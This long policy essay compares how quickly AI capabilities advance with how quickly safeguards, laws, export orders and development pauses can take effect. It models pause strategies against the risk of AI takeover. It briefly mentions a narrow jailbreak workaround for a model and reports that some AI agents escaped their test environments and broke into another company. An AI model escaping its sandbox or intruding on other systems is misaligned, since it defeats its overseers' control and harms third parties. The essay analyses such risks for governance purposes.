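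AI can write and check code, but the plans for SL5 also require people to build the rooms, manufacture the chips and vet the staff. Thiergart considers the US government's security clearance process too slow for AI companies. Nevo expects attackers to adopt new AI tools quickly, while defenders often need evaluations, approvals and coordination before they can install anything on a critical system.

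A simple formula shows how much the slow parts matter. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster and the tasks follow one another, then:

**new response time = old response time × (s/k + 1 − s)**

If a security programme would take 60 months and AI makes 40% of the work ten times faster, the programme still takes 38 months. It could never take less than 36, however fast AI did its share. If the software work happens while the buildings go up, AI may save no time at all, because the programme can't finish before construction does. But if AI tripled the pace of its own progress, the lead time for a work-year threshold would fall by two-thirds. The margin would then shrink, because faster AI would shorten the notice more than the response.

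The argument is weaker for safeguards that are mostly software, such as Anthropic's filters, which could be improved as quickly as the models they guard. It is less clear how far the argument applies to alignment research. Much of that research happens on computers, but its results are hard to check, and current models are still weak at work that is hard to check. Institutions can also do some of their slow work in advance, such as vetting staff before there is a model that needs guarding.

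The table gives the durations for each safeguard. Person-years measure labour, so a team of ten could do 20 person-years of work in two years if it divided the work perfectly.

| Safeguard | Observed or estimated duration | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening existing filters against a new jailbreak | Days to weeks | Moderate: a company's target, supported by its own experiments |
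| Activating ASL-3 after much of the preparation | Less than 3 months | Good: documented, but for one company |
| ASL-3 from commitment to activation | 20 months | Good for the dates, weak as a minimum for other companies |
| Most of RAND's urgent measures for protecting weights | About 1 year | Moderate: expert judgement from 2024 |
| Activating SL5 after all the preparation | 6 months | Weak: a goal that nobody has yet met |
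| SL5 including chips, buildings and staff | Roughly 3–5 years | Weak to moderate: an illustrative estimate and a target date |
| Verifying seL4 without modern AI | 20 person-years | Good: a completed project |
| Verifying one system's mathematics with AI | 1–2 times as long as writing the paper | Weak: one company's account |
| Aligning superintelligent AI | Unknown, possibly many years | Very weak: conflicting expert judgements |

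## How long laws and government orders take

Companies can build most of these safeguards voluntarily, but governments can also require them. The response time for a legal requirement runs from the formal proposal to the first day officials can enforce it. This is a minimum, because companies may still have engineering to do afterwards. Time spent arguing before the proposal counts as decision delay.

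By this measure, the European Union (EU) took more than five years to bring advanced AI models under enforceable rules. In June 2026 the US government sent a company a letter, and the company withdrew two models the same day.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and helps enforce them, put forward the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The other dates come from the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

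| Step | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 |
| Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
| The Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 63 |
| Rules begin for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 | 79 |
| Rules begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 87 |

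Lawmaking took up 39 of the 63 months before the European Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Lawmakers deliberately allowed the other 24 months, giving developers a year to prepare and then a year in which they had duties but the Commission could not yet fine them. The Commission can now demand documents, test models, order developers to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

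The figure of 63 months somewhat overstates how long these rules took, because the 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models and lawmakers added them during the negotiations. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gives 44 months, still twice the 22-month lead time for a work-year threshold. Lawmakers also had a bill under way that they could add to, which a government starting from nothing would lack.

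In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which were due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027. One reason, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to give companies the technical standards and guidelines they needed before the rules applied. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, which was six days before the first of the old deadlines. So EU lawmakers can amend an existing law in about eight months when a deadline is close. However, an amendment that tightened the rules would probably meet more resistance than this one, which gave companies more time.

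A regulator may also gain the power to enforce a rule before it has the staff to do so. When the European Commission announced that it was starting to enforce the AI Act, its panel of 60 independent experts had only recently met for the first time. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Commission added that enforcement would depend on member states giving their own authorities enough resources.

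### California and New York

American states have moved faster, with narrower laws. California's first attempt was SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Legislators weakened the bill by dropping a planned state regulator and limiting the attorney general's power to act before any harm occurred, according to Tech Policy Press. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

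Its successor, SB 53, was introduced in January 2025. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The process took just under 12 months from introduction to taking effect, or almost 23 months including the failed first attempt.

Wilson Sonsini (2025) describes SB 53 as a "pared-back successor" to the vetoed bill. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. The law also protects whistleblowers, sets up a way to report serious safety incidents to the state, and lets the attorney general seek penalties from companies that don't comply. It doesn't require models to be approved before release. It affects the margin mainly by shortening the observation delay, because officials should hear about problems sooner.

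Three of the 12 months were spent waiting for the law to take effect. In California, ordinary bills signed in the autumn take effect on the following 1 January, while urgency measures take effect on signature, according to the state's chamber of commerce (CalChamber 2024). Legislators can avoid the wait only if two-thirds of each house votes for an urgency measure.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about three months after it was introduced in March. The governor then had until the end of the year to decide, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and signed it on 19 December with changes that brought it closer to California's law. Large developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours of learning about them, but only from 1 January 2027, according to CIO Dive. The requirement will therefore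 take effect 22 months after the bill was introduced, with most of that time coming after the legislature's vote.

At the current pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach a work-month threshold in 9.5 months, too soon for any of these laws to take effect. A law as quick as SB 53 would take effect ten months before models reached a work-year threshold. One as slow as the RAISE Act would take effect just as models reached it, if legislators introduced the bill today.

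Congress has been slower than either state. On 2 June 2026, a broad federal AI bill was still a discussion draft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier congressional report and that consensus was hard to reach (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

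### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Johnson was describing what scholars of technology law call the *pacing problem*, in which technology changes faster than the law can. In a well-known version from *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), Larry Downes wrote that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert used the name in their collection *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), where Marchant identifies two causes: lawmakers tend to assume that technology will stay as it is, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to adjust. Because of the first cause, even a law passed on time can fail to fit the technology, as the AI Act would have if nobody had added general-purpose models.

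The trigger-level formula shows how early a slow law must be proposed to be in time. Suppose the danger begins when models reach a horizon of one work-year, and a law takes 63 months. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they will double 17.5 times in that period, so the law must be proposed when the best models have a horizon of about 39 seconds. GPT-4 was well past that in early 2023. If horizons double every seven months, the trigger level is about four hours, which models passed in late 2025.

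A parliament probably wouldn't regulate catastrophic risks from a system that fails at most one-minute tasks. David Collingridge explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission from the early days of motoring, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

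Collingridge recommended responding to this problem, the *Collingridge dilemma*, with decisions that people can easily correct later. He did not expect better forecasting to solve it. Capability trends supply some of the early information he thought would be missing, but they are much better evidence of how capable models will be than of which harms will follow.

Even good information may not produce a law. In December 2024 Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wrote that the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation by the end of 2025. "The evidence is now all in the open," Brundage argued in *Time's Up for AI Policy*, though he admitted that his case was not airtight. The deadline passed without such a law, and Congress was still at an impasse nine months later. If Brundage was right about the evidence, lawmakers had the information they needed but did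 not agree on what it meant.

### How fast governments move in an emergency

Once most legislators accept that a danger is real, they can pass a law in days. Three well-known cases outside AI show the pace.

| Law | Formal proposal | Became law | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Coronavirus Act | 19 March 2020 | 25 March 2020 | 6 |
| New Zealand's ban on most semi-automatic firearms | 1 April 2019 | 11 April 2019 | 10 |
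| US bank rescue (Emergency Economic Stabilization Act) | 20 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 13 |

The table covers only cases in which parliaments acted, so it shows how fast lawmaking can be rather than how fast it usually is. Its day counts also leave out most of the delay. The World Health Organization had declared an international emergency seven weeks before the British government introduced its bill. In the United States, the House of Representatives voted down the first version of the bank rescue. Share prices plunged, and the House passed an amended version four days after the first vote.

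The laws also took time to work. New Zealand's government had to buy back the banned guns, and owners had until 20 December, eight months after the law passed, to hand them in. The US Treasury made its first investments in banks on 28 October. It had asked Congress for money to buy the banks' bad mortgage assets, but it bought shares in the banks instead, which the law was broad enough to allow.

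All three parliaments were reacting to something that had already happened. A forecast that AI will cross a threshold in 18 months does not create the same agreement among legislators. If they wait for the first serious harm, they may pass a law within two weeks, but it will be too late to prevent that harm.

The same contrast appears in international law. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, governments took five months to adopt a convention on notifying one another of such accidents, and it came into force a month later. It required little beyond sharing information. Expert meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines, and more than 12 years later they have produced no treaty. If governments agree on one, countries will still have to ratify it. An agreement to halt AI development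 would require much more of governments than the Chernobyl convention did.

### Orders under existing powers

A government that already has the legal power to act does not have to wait for a new law. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required a licence to export or transfer the models, or to give any foreign person access to them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably separate American users from foreign ones, so it shut off both models for everyone (S&P Global, 2026).

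The department's authority probably came from a 2018 export-control law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The law allows officials to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such letters about computer chips bound for China, but never one this broad. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, later told Congress that the letter had required no review by other departments. The response took hours because Congress had already done the slower work of passing the law eight years earlier, with other exports in mind.

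The government also reversed itself quickly. In late June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies (Bove 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It ended the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the letter, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

Officials can sometimes get a company to act without sending a letter. According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. Kessler said companies now knew that his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate.

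An order of this kind works for a model that runs on the company's own servers. It can't recall weights that people have already downloaded or stolen, and this one did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using the models for research. Even a fast cutoff of customers' access would be the wrong response to a danger that begins inside the company.

Governments can also ask companies for voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord, which commits them to internal controls and outside audits. It has no enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called it "morally binding". The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. Those deadlines are three to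 four months from signature, much faster than any of the laws. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, so the December deadline shows how long it takes to hire an auditor but not how long it takes to find and fix a problem.

### Legal authority, courts and technical staff

The measures on AI differ in speed by a factor of thousands.

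| Measure | Time from formal start to effect |
|---|---|
| Export-control letter to Anthropic | Less than a day |
| Safety teams and auditors under the White House Accord | 3 months, if companies meet the deadline |
| California's SB 53 | 12 months, or 23 including SB 1047 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 22 months |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | 63 months |
| International rules on autonomous weapons | More than 12 years so far, without a treaty |

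Existing legal authority explains much of the difference, but it covers only what an earlier legislature allowed. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary system in which companies can show the government new models before release. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have made the system compulsory without authority from an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

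Such a defeat can use up months. In November 2021, after about two months of drafting, the US workplace safety agency used an emergency power to make large employers require vaccination or regular tests for COVID-19. A court suspended the rule a day after it was issued, and another revived it in December. The Supreme Court blocked it on 13 January 2022 because the agency had probably exceeded its authority, so the government had no working rule four months after drafting began. A compulsory approval system for AI models could also be blocked if it rested on a law with another purpose.

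In December 2025 Trump told federal agencies to challenge in court state AI laws they consider too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could delay a law if a judge suspends the law while the case is pending.

A shortage of technical staff slows governments less visibly, because officials can sign an order without understanding the model. But they need experts to decide which model to restrict and when it is safe to lift the restriction. Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that the government had done "no preparatory work" and had not hired the experts it needed, and he called the result an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models, as quoted by PYMNTS. His service in the previous administration may colour his view. Staff matter more when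 the time for review is short. A draft of the June order gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, and the final version cut that to 30 after companies objected, according to PPC Land. METR usually needs at least a week or two just to measure one model's time horizon.

### Whether fast orders are arbitrary

Critics of the June letter accept that it was fast but doubt that it was well targeted. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the concern. As Anthropic understood it, someone had found a way around Fable 5's protections by asking it to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that this workaround was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work without it. If so, an attacker could have used one of those models instead, and customers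 lost 18 days of access for very little gain in safety.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the danger. Kessler told Congress that the government had based its decision on its own evaluation of the risks, but the government has not published that evaluation, so outsiders can't tell who was right. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it was unclear which new assurances had persuaded officials to lift the restrictions by the end of June.

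Secrecy also creates a problem for later warnings. If companies don't know what triggers an order, they can't prepare the right safeguards. They may also hesitate to report a weakness that could get a model withdrawn, which would lengthen the observation delay. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it.

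There is still a reasonable case for fast orders, because officials who wrongly suspend a model can restore it within weeks, while harm from a model they wrongly leave available may be permanent. Collingridge favoured correctable decisions of this kind. The case is weaker for long or repeated suspensions, which would deprive hospitals and software companies of tools they use for defence.

The critics object mostly to the missing criteria, not the speed. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Under such a law, officials could still act the same day, then publish their evidence and face a prompt review. But Congress would have to pass the law first, and it has not yet agreed on one.

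## How long a pause takes to arrange and how much time it buys

The order that cut off Anthropic's two models in June did not stop the company from developing new ones. A pause in development would, and it would lengthen the lead time for every other response. Its value depends on how soon it can start and how far it delays the dangerous capability, which can be much less than the length of the pause. If hospitals need nine more months to prepare, the capability has to arrive nine months later, and a nine-month pause might not delay it that long.

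### One company

A company can pause as soon as its managers agree. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his announcement, which says the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

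Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model in research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law to require a similar wait, of 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a government agency lengthen it.

A day after the announcement, Lifland published the AI Futures Project's estimates of what each measure would achieve. Two of the estimates use another milestone, *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*, meaning AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

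| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it up throughout | About 2 weeks to a Superhuman AI Researcher, 4 weeks to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
| 60–90-day wait required by law | About 2 months to a Superhuman AI Researcher, 3.5–5 months to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |

The six-week pause delays progress by only a few days because research continues during it. Anthropic's staff can still run experiments with help from existing models, and the training run that starts in January can use whatever they discover. The 14-day wait is shorter but delays progress more, because it applies to each new model and keeps the newest one from being used to speed up research.

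Slowing the growth of computing power could also buy time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple theoretical model in which time horizons depend on computing power and on algorithms, which researchers improve by running experiments. In this model, if computing power grows half as fast, each doubling of the time horizon takes twice as long. That would stretch the lead time for a work-year threshold from 22 months at the current rate to about 45. Postponing one training run doesn't slow the growth of computing power, so it would leave the model's doubling time unchanged. The model assumes that better software can't set off an intelligence explosion by itself. If it can, limits on chips would buy less time.

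The AI Futures Project's figures are medians from very wide ranges. The estimate for the 60–90-day wait generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland thinks the 2–3-day estimate is slightly too low. The exact numbers of days are less well supported than the conclusion that a repeated wait buys more time than a single delay.

The pretraining delay gives Anthropic's security staff a full six more weeks to prepare for this particular model, because nobody can steal the weights of a model that doesn't exist. The delay may also set Anthropic back considerably against its competitors. Amodei calls it "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is describing Anthropic's own loss, which can be large even if the race as a whole barely slows.

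A company that slows down alone leaves its competitors free to continue. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI, rather than any single lab.

### Every company in one country

The US government could quickly set up a slowdown of American AI companies, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. In the simplest version, companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a better one. Companies might still prepare training data for use after the pause, and their staff could find ways to run models more efficiently. Some versions might need approval from Congress, which could take far longer than the technical arrangements.

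Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a slowdown instead of a halt. They would limit research on AI capabilities to 15% of each company's computing power, down from 64% in their example. Each company would log every job that runs on its chips, label it as capability research or not, and publish the totals after an independent audit.

Larsen and Dean estimate that if the cap began in January 2027, it would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use it to set up something more durable. They published the proposal quickly and have little confidence in any single detail.

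### The lead over China

A country that won't let a rival overtake it can pause only for as long as its lead lasts. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but expects that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Chinese developers make much of their progress by using algorithms that Americans discovered and by *distillation*, which means training a model on a better model's answers. They would have less to copy if American companies stopped improving their models.

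Other estimates are similar. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a pause by the United States alone might buy around six months.

A unilateral pause can last roughly six months to a year if the United States wants to stay ahead. That might be enough time to finish safeguards that a company has nearly completed, but it is much less than the three to five years needed to build the strongest security from scratch. If the United States uses up its lead now, it can't pause again without falling behind when models are more dangerous, unless it regains the lead first.

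If China can steal the best American model soon after training ends, the American lead is worth very little, and going faster doesn't protect it. A slowdown that gives companies time to improve their security could leave the United States further ahead later.

### What safety research has to achieve in a year

A pause makes AI safer only if people use the time well. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a government could promise both a *risk ceiling* and a *development deadline*. The risk ceiling limits the danger, in any month, of a catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The development deadline limits how late AI may reach any given level of ability. It is set at 12 months, taken from the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long a rival would need to catch up, and it covers every level of ability because a rival could overtake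 at any of them.

Gan's scenario starts when AI can do all of a company's software engineering and ends with Top-Expert-Dominating AI. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, again following the AI Futures Project. The company divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, among customers, capability research and safety research. Danger comes both from having a capable model and from advancing to a stronger one:

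**danger per month = (danger of the current model + danger per step × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)**

A company that goes more slowly takes smaller steps each month, but they add up to the same progress, so their total danger stays the same. It also spends longer with each dangerous model, which increases the danger from having it. In the formula, only safety knowledge reduces both kinds of danger.

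Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan estimates this from the AI Futures Project's guess that a system of risk limits could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. If a 12-month pause has the same effect, a month of research with 5% of the company's computing power removes 8.3% of all later danger.

The scenario's ceiling on danger is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, having the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with all the computing power, so the work takes about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months (the original 18 plus 12). But if safety research is only half as productive as Gan's figure, the work takes 34 months, and no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. Meeting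 both requires productivity of at least 57% of Gan's figure.

Gan also describes a plan that keeps both. For the first 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original development path, one year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research gets the rest.

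This plan works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan's figure. The chance of catastrophe is 8% at that threshold and 2% if the figure is right. Between 57% and 69%, Gan can't say whether any plan would work. Customers get no service for 30 months, but they lose only 13% of the total value over five years, because service then returns to full speed and most of the value comes late. If the government could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as Gan's figure, 7.5 months of it at the start would be enough. Customers would then lose 4.1% over five years, and the chance of catastrophe could be as high as 8%.

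### Six ways to slow down

Gan compares six rules for pacing AI. The last column shows how each rule's outcome compares with going at full speed if safety research achieves nothing.

| Rule | What the company must do | Change in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Give safety research 25% of computing power, leaving 7.7% for capability research | Up 5.4 percentage points |
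| Pause for customers | Use all computing power to serve customers for 12 months | Down 4.7 points if it starts immediately |
| Pause with safety research | Move capability research's share to safety research for 12 months | Down 4.7 points if it starts immediately |
| Older models for research | Do capability research with the model of 21 months earlier | Up 16.8 points |
| Safety floor | Give safety research part of the customers' share | No change |
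| Risk ceiling | Slow down whenever danger would pass the limit | Not comparable: AI never reaches the final milestone |

Using older models for research does worst because it slows progress most near the end, when the company already has very dangerous models. An early pause does better because the first model isn't very dangerous. Computing power also keeps growing during the pause, so the company later moves through the dangerous levels more quickly. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk.

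That benefit assumes, optimistically, that taking a step quickly is no more dangerous than taking it slowly. The AI Futures Project worries that if chips pile up unused under an international agreement and the agreement then collapses, AI could advance extremely fast.

When safety research does work, the results are much better. Gan tried ten sets of assumptions about how the research performs, and across them compute floors lowered the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points. A pause with safety research lowered it by 21 to 68 points. The risk ceiling's effect ranged from raising the chance by 24 points to lowering it by 74.

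A risk ceiling also makes the length of the delay unpredictable. The delay lasts 12 months if safety research is as productive as Gan's figure implies, 25 months if half as productive and 52 months if a quarter as productive. The other rules set the delay in advance but leave the risk uncertain. Under those rules, a government with a one-year lead can promise to stay ahead of its rival, but it can't also promise a particular level of safety without knowing more about how productive safety research is.

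The best time to pause depends on how well early research carries over to later models. In the basic scenario, the best time is right at the start, and a 12-month pause with safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If instead safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by the end, the best time is after about nine months. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that nobody can time a pause precisely, and recommends limits that governments can tighten or loosen as they learn more.

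All these percentages depend on judgements, not measurements. Gan also assumes that companies obey the rules and treats the rival only as a fixed 12-month limit, so it can't speed up or agree to slow down. Still, the main result doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A one-year delay can be very valuable or nearly useless, depending on how much danger researchers can remove in that year.

### What an international halt needs

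If rivals pause too, a country's lead no longer limits how long it can wait. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement that the United States and China would lead. They expect that a pause by those two countries alone would last only until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. For a longer pause, nearly every other country would have to join or face pressure to stop.

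The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would cover new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

Inspectors have to know where the chips are to check that nobody is breaking the limit. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Governments would track new chips from the factory. Anyone whose chips have more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access.

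Better algorithms let people do more with fewer chips, so counting chips isn't enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, one chip could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years. The agreement would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, so governments could monitor it partly by interviewing them. Countries that broke the rules would first face sanctions, and other countries might eventually act to disrupt their projects.

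Most of the tools for verifying a pause do not exist yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a government that prioritized verification could have minimal versions in months and more robust ones in a few years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests first developing and piloting the tools, then having expert attackers try to defeat them, then manufacturing and installing them. Funding has been small. The report mentions $4.1 million in 2024 for one kind of chip-based safeguard and an expected $2–10 million, announced in 2025, for similar work.

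These estimates cover the technology but not the negotiations. Talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for more than a decade without producing a treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will, and propose starting with smaller steps to build trust. But *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that the specialised supply chain for chips gives governments a lot of leverage.

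| Who pauses | Time to set up | Time it could buy |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | Little, if the government has the legal authority | About 6–12 months |
| The United States and China | Months for minimal checks, a few years for robust ones, plus negotiations | Probably a couple of years |
| Nearly all countries | At least as long, with more countries to persuade | Years, possibly decades |

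An international pause could start quickly without preparation, but it would be much cruder. The AI Futures Project suggests that each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips, because inspectors would have no good way to tell what the chips were doing.

### Three positions on pausing

Lifland and the rest of the AI Futures Project want to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. A pause would allow time for talks and show China that the United States is serious. If China still insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind, so the pause would use up some of their lead but not necessarily all of it. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments must control everyone who could run it, which is harder than controlling who trains the next one. Miotti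 (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, likewise urges governments to act before another warning shot.

The weak point of this plan is its schedule, because negotiators would have to reach an agreement and engineers would have to set up at least minimal checks in about a year. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be prepared to threaten China with "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Even a failed attempt would give companies time to improve security, but it would leave a smaller lead for a second pause.

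Others want American companies to slow down without stopping. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is its computing power, which is about nine times China's, rather than its lead of a few months. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, so it could match that company's research effort with less than a third of its own and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Slowing down may also prevent serious mistakes. OpenAI has lost weeks to months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Its AI agents escaped from their test environments during the summer and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

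This is a good argument that a moderate slowdown need not hand the lead to China, but it depends on the United States keeping its advantage in chips and on Chinese companies being unable to steal what American ones discover. What people mean by slowing down also matters. In a comment in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, who signed an open letter in favour of pacing, describes a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's". At that rate, models would cross a work-year threshold in less than the 22 months that today's rate implies.

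The case against pausing is that it would stop careful developers first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and because AI offers great benefits in medicine and reducing poverty. He also expects well-designed AI to be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. If a pause let a less careful country take the lead, people might lose those benefits and face more danger. Even Gan's most cautious successful plan, which assumes that no rival overtakes, would leave customers without service for two and a half years.

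These are strong reasons against a long halt by one country, especially if nobody knows how to use the time to make AI safer. They are weaker against a slowdown short enough to keep that country ahead, which Amodei supports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. The reasons are also weaker against a halt that China joins, because neither country would fall behind. Such a halt would still postpone the benefits of more capable AI, possibly for decades, and people who think the danger is small have good reason to believe it is not worth the delay.

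## The time society has before a capability spreads

A pause delays a capability for everyone. Even without one, new capabilities usually appear first in a few models that companies guard closely, and only later in models that are cheap or that anyone can download. Defenders who learn what the guarded models can do get a second warning, this time about something AI can already do.

### Why the buffer ends

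Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that society should use this period, the adaptation buffer, to prepare. The buffer ends because matching an ability costs much less than reaching it first. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020. Two years later another company advertised the same performance for a tenth of the cost. If costs keep falling tenfold every two years:

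**years until a group can afford to match an ability = 2 × log₁₀(original cost / the group's budget)**

A group with $1 million could match a $100 million model after four years. Society usually has much less time than that, because once a single developer matches the model and publishes its weights, the capability is available to everyone.

Toner concludes that a government trying to keep a given ability from criminals forever would have to monitor more and more people, with less and less success. She would rather delay the spread for a while and use the time well. Companies can lengthen the buffer by keeping their newest models private for months or years. Testers can forecast specific dangerous abilities more clearly, so that people start preparing before those abilities exist. If a response only has to be ready when the capability spreads, the notice is the lead time before the capability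 first appears plus the buffer.

### Reducing harm after a capability has spread

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. They divide the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and the initial harm leads to wider damage. Technical safeguards and pauses act on the first two stages, and adaptation on the other three.

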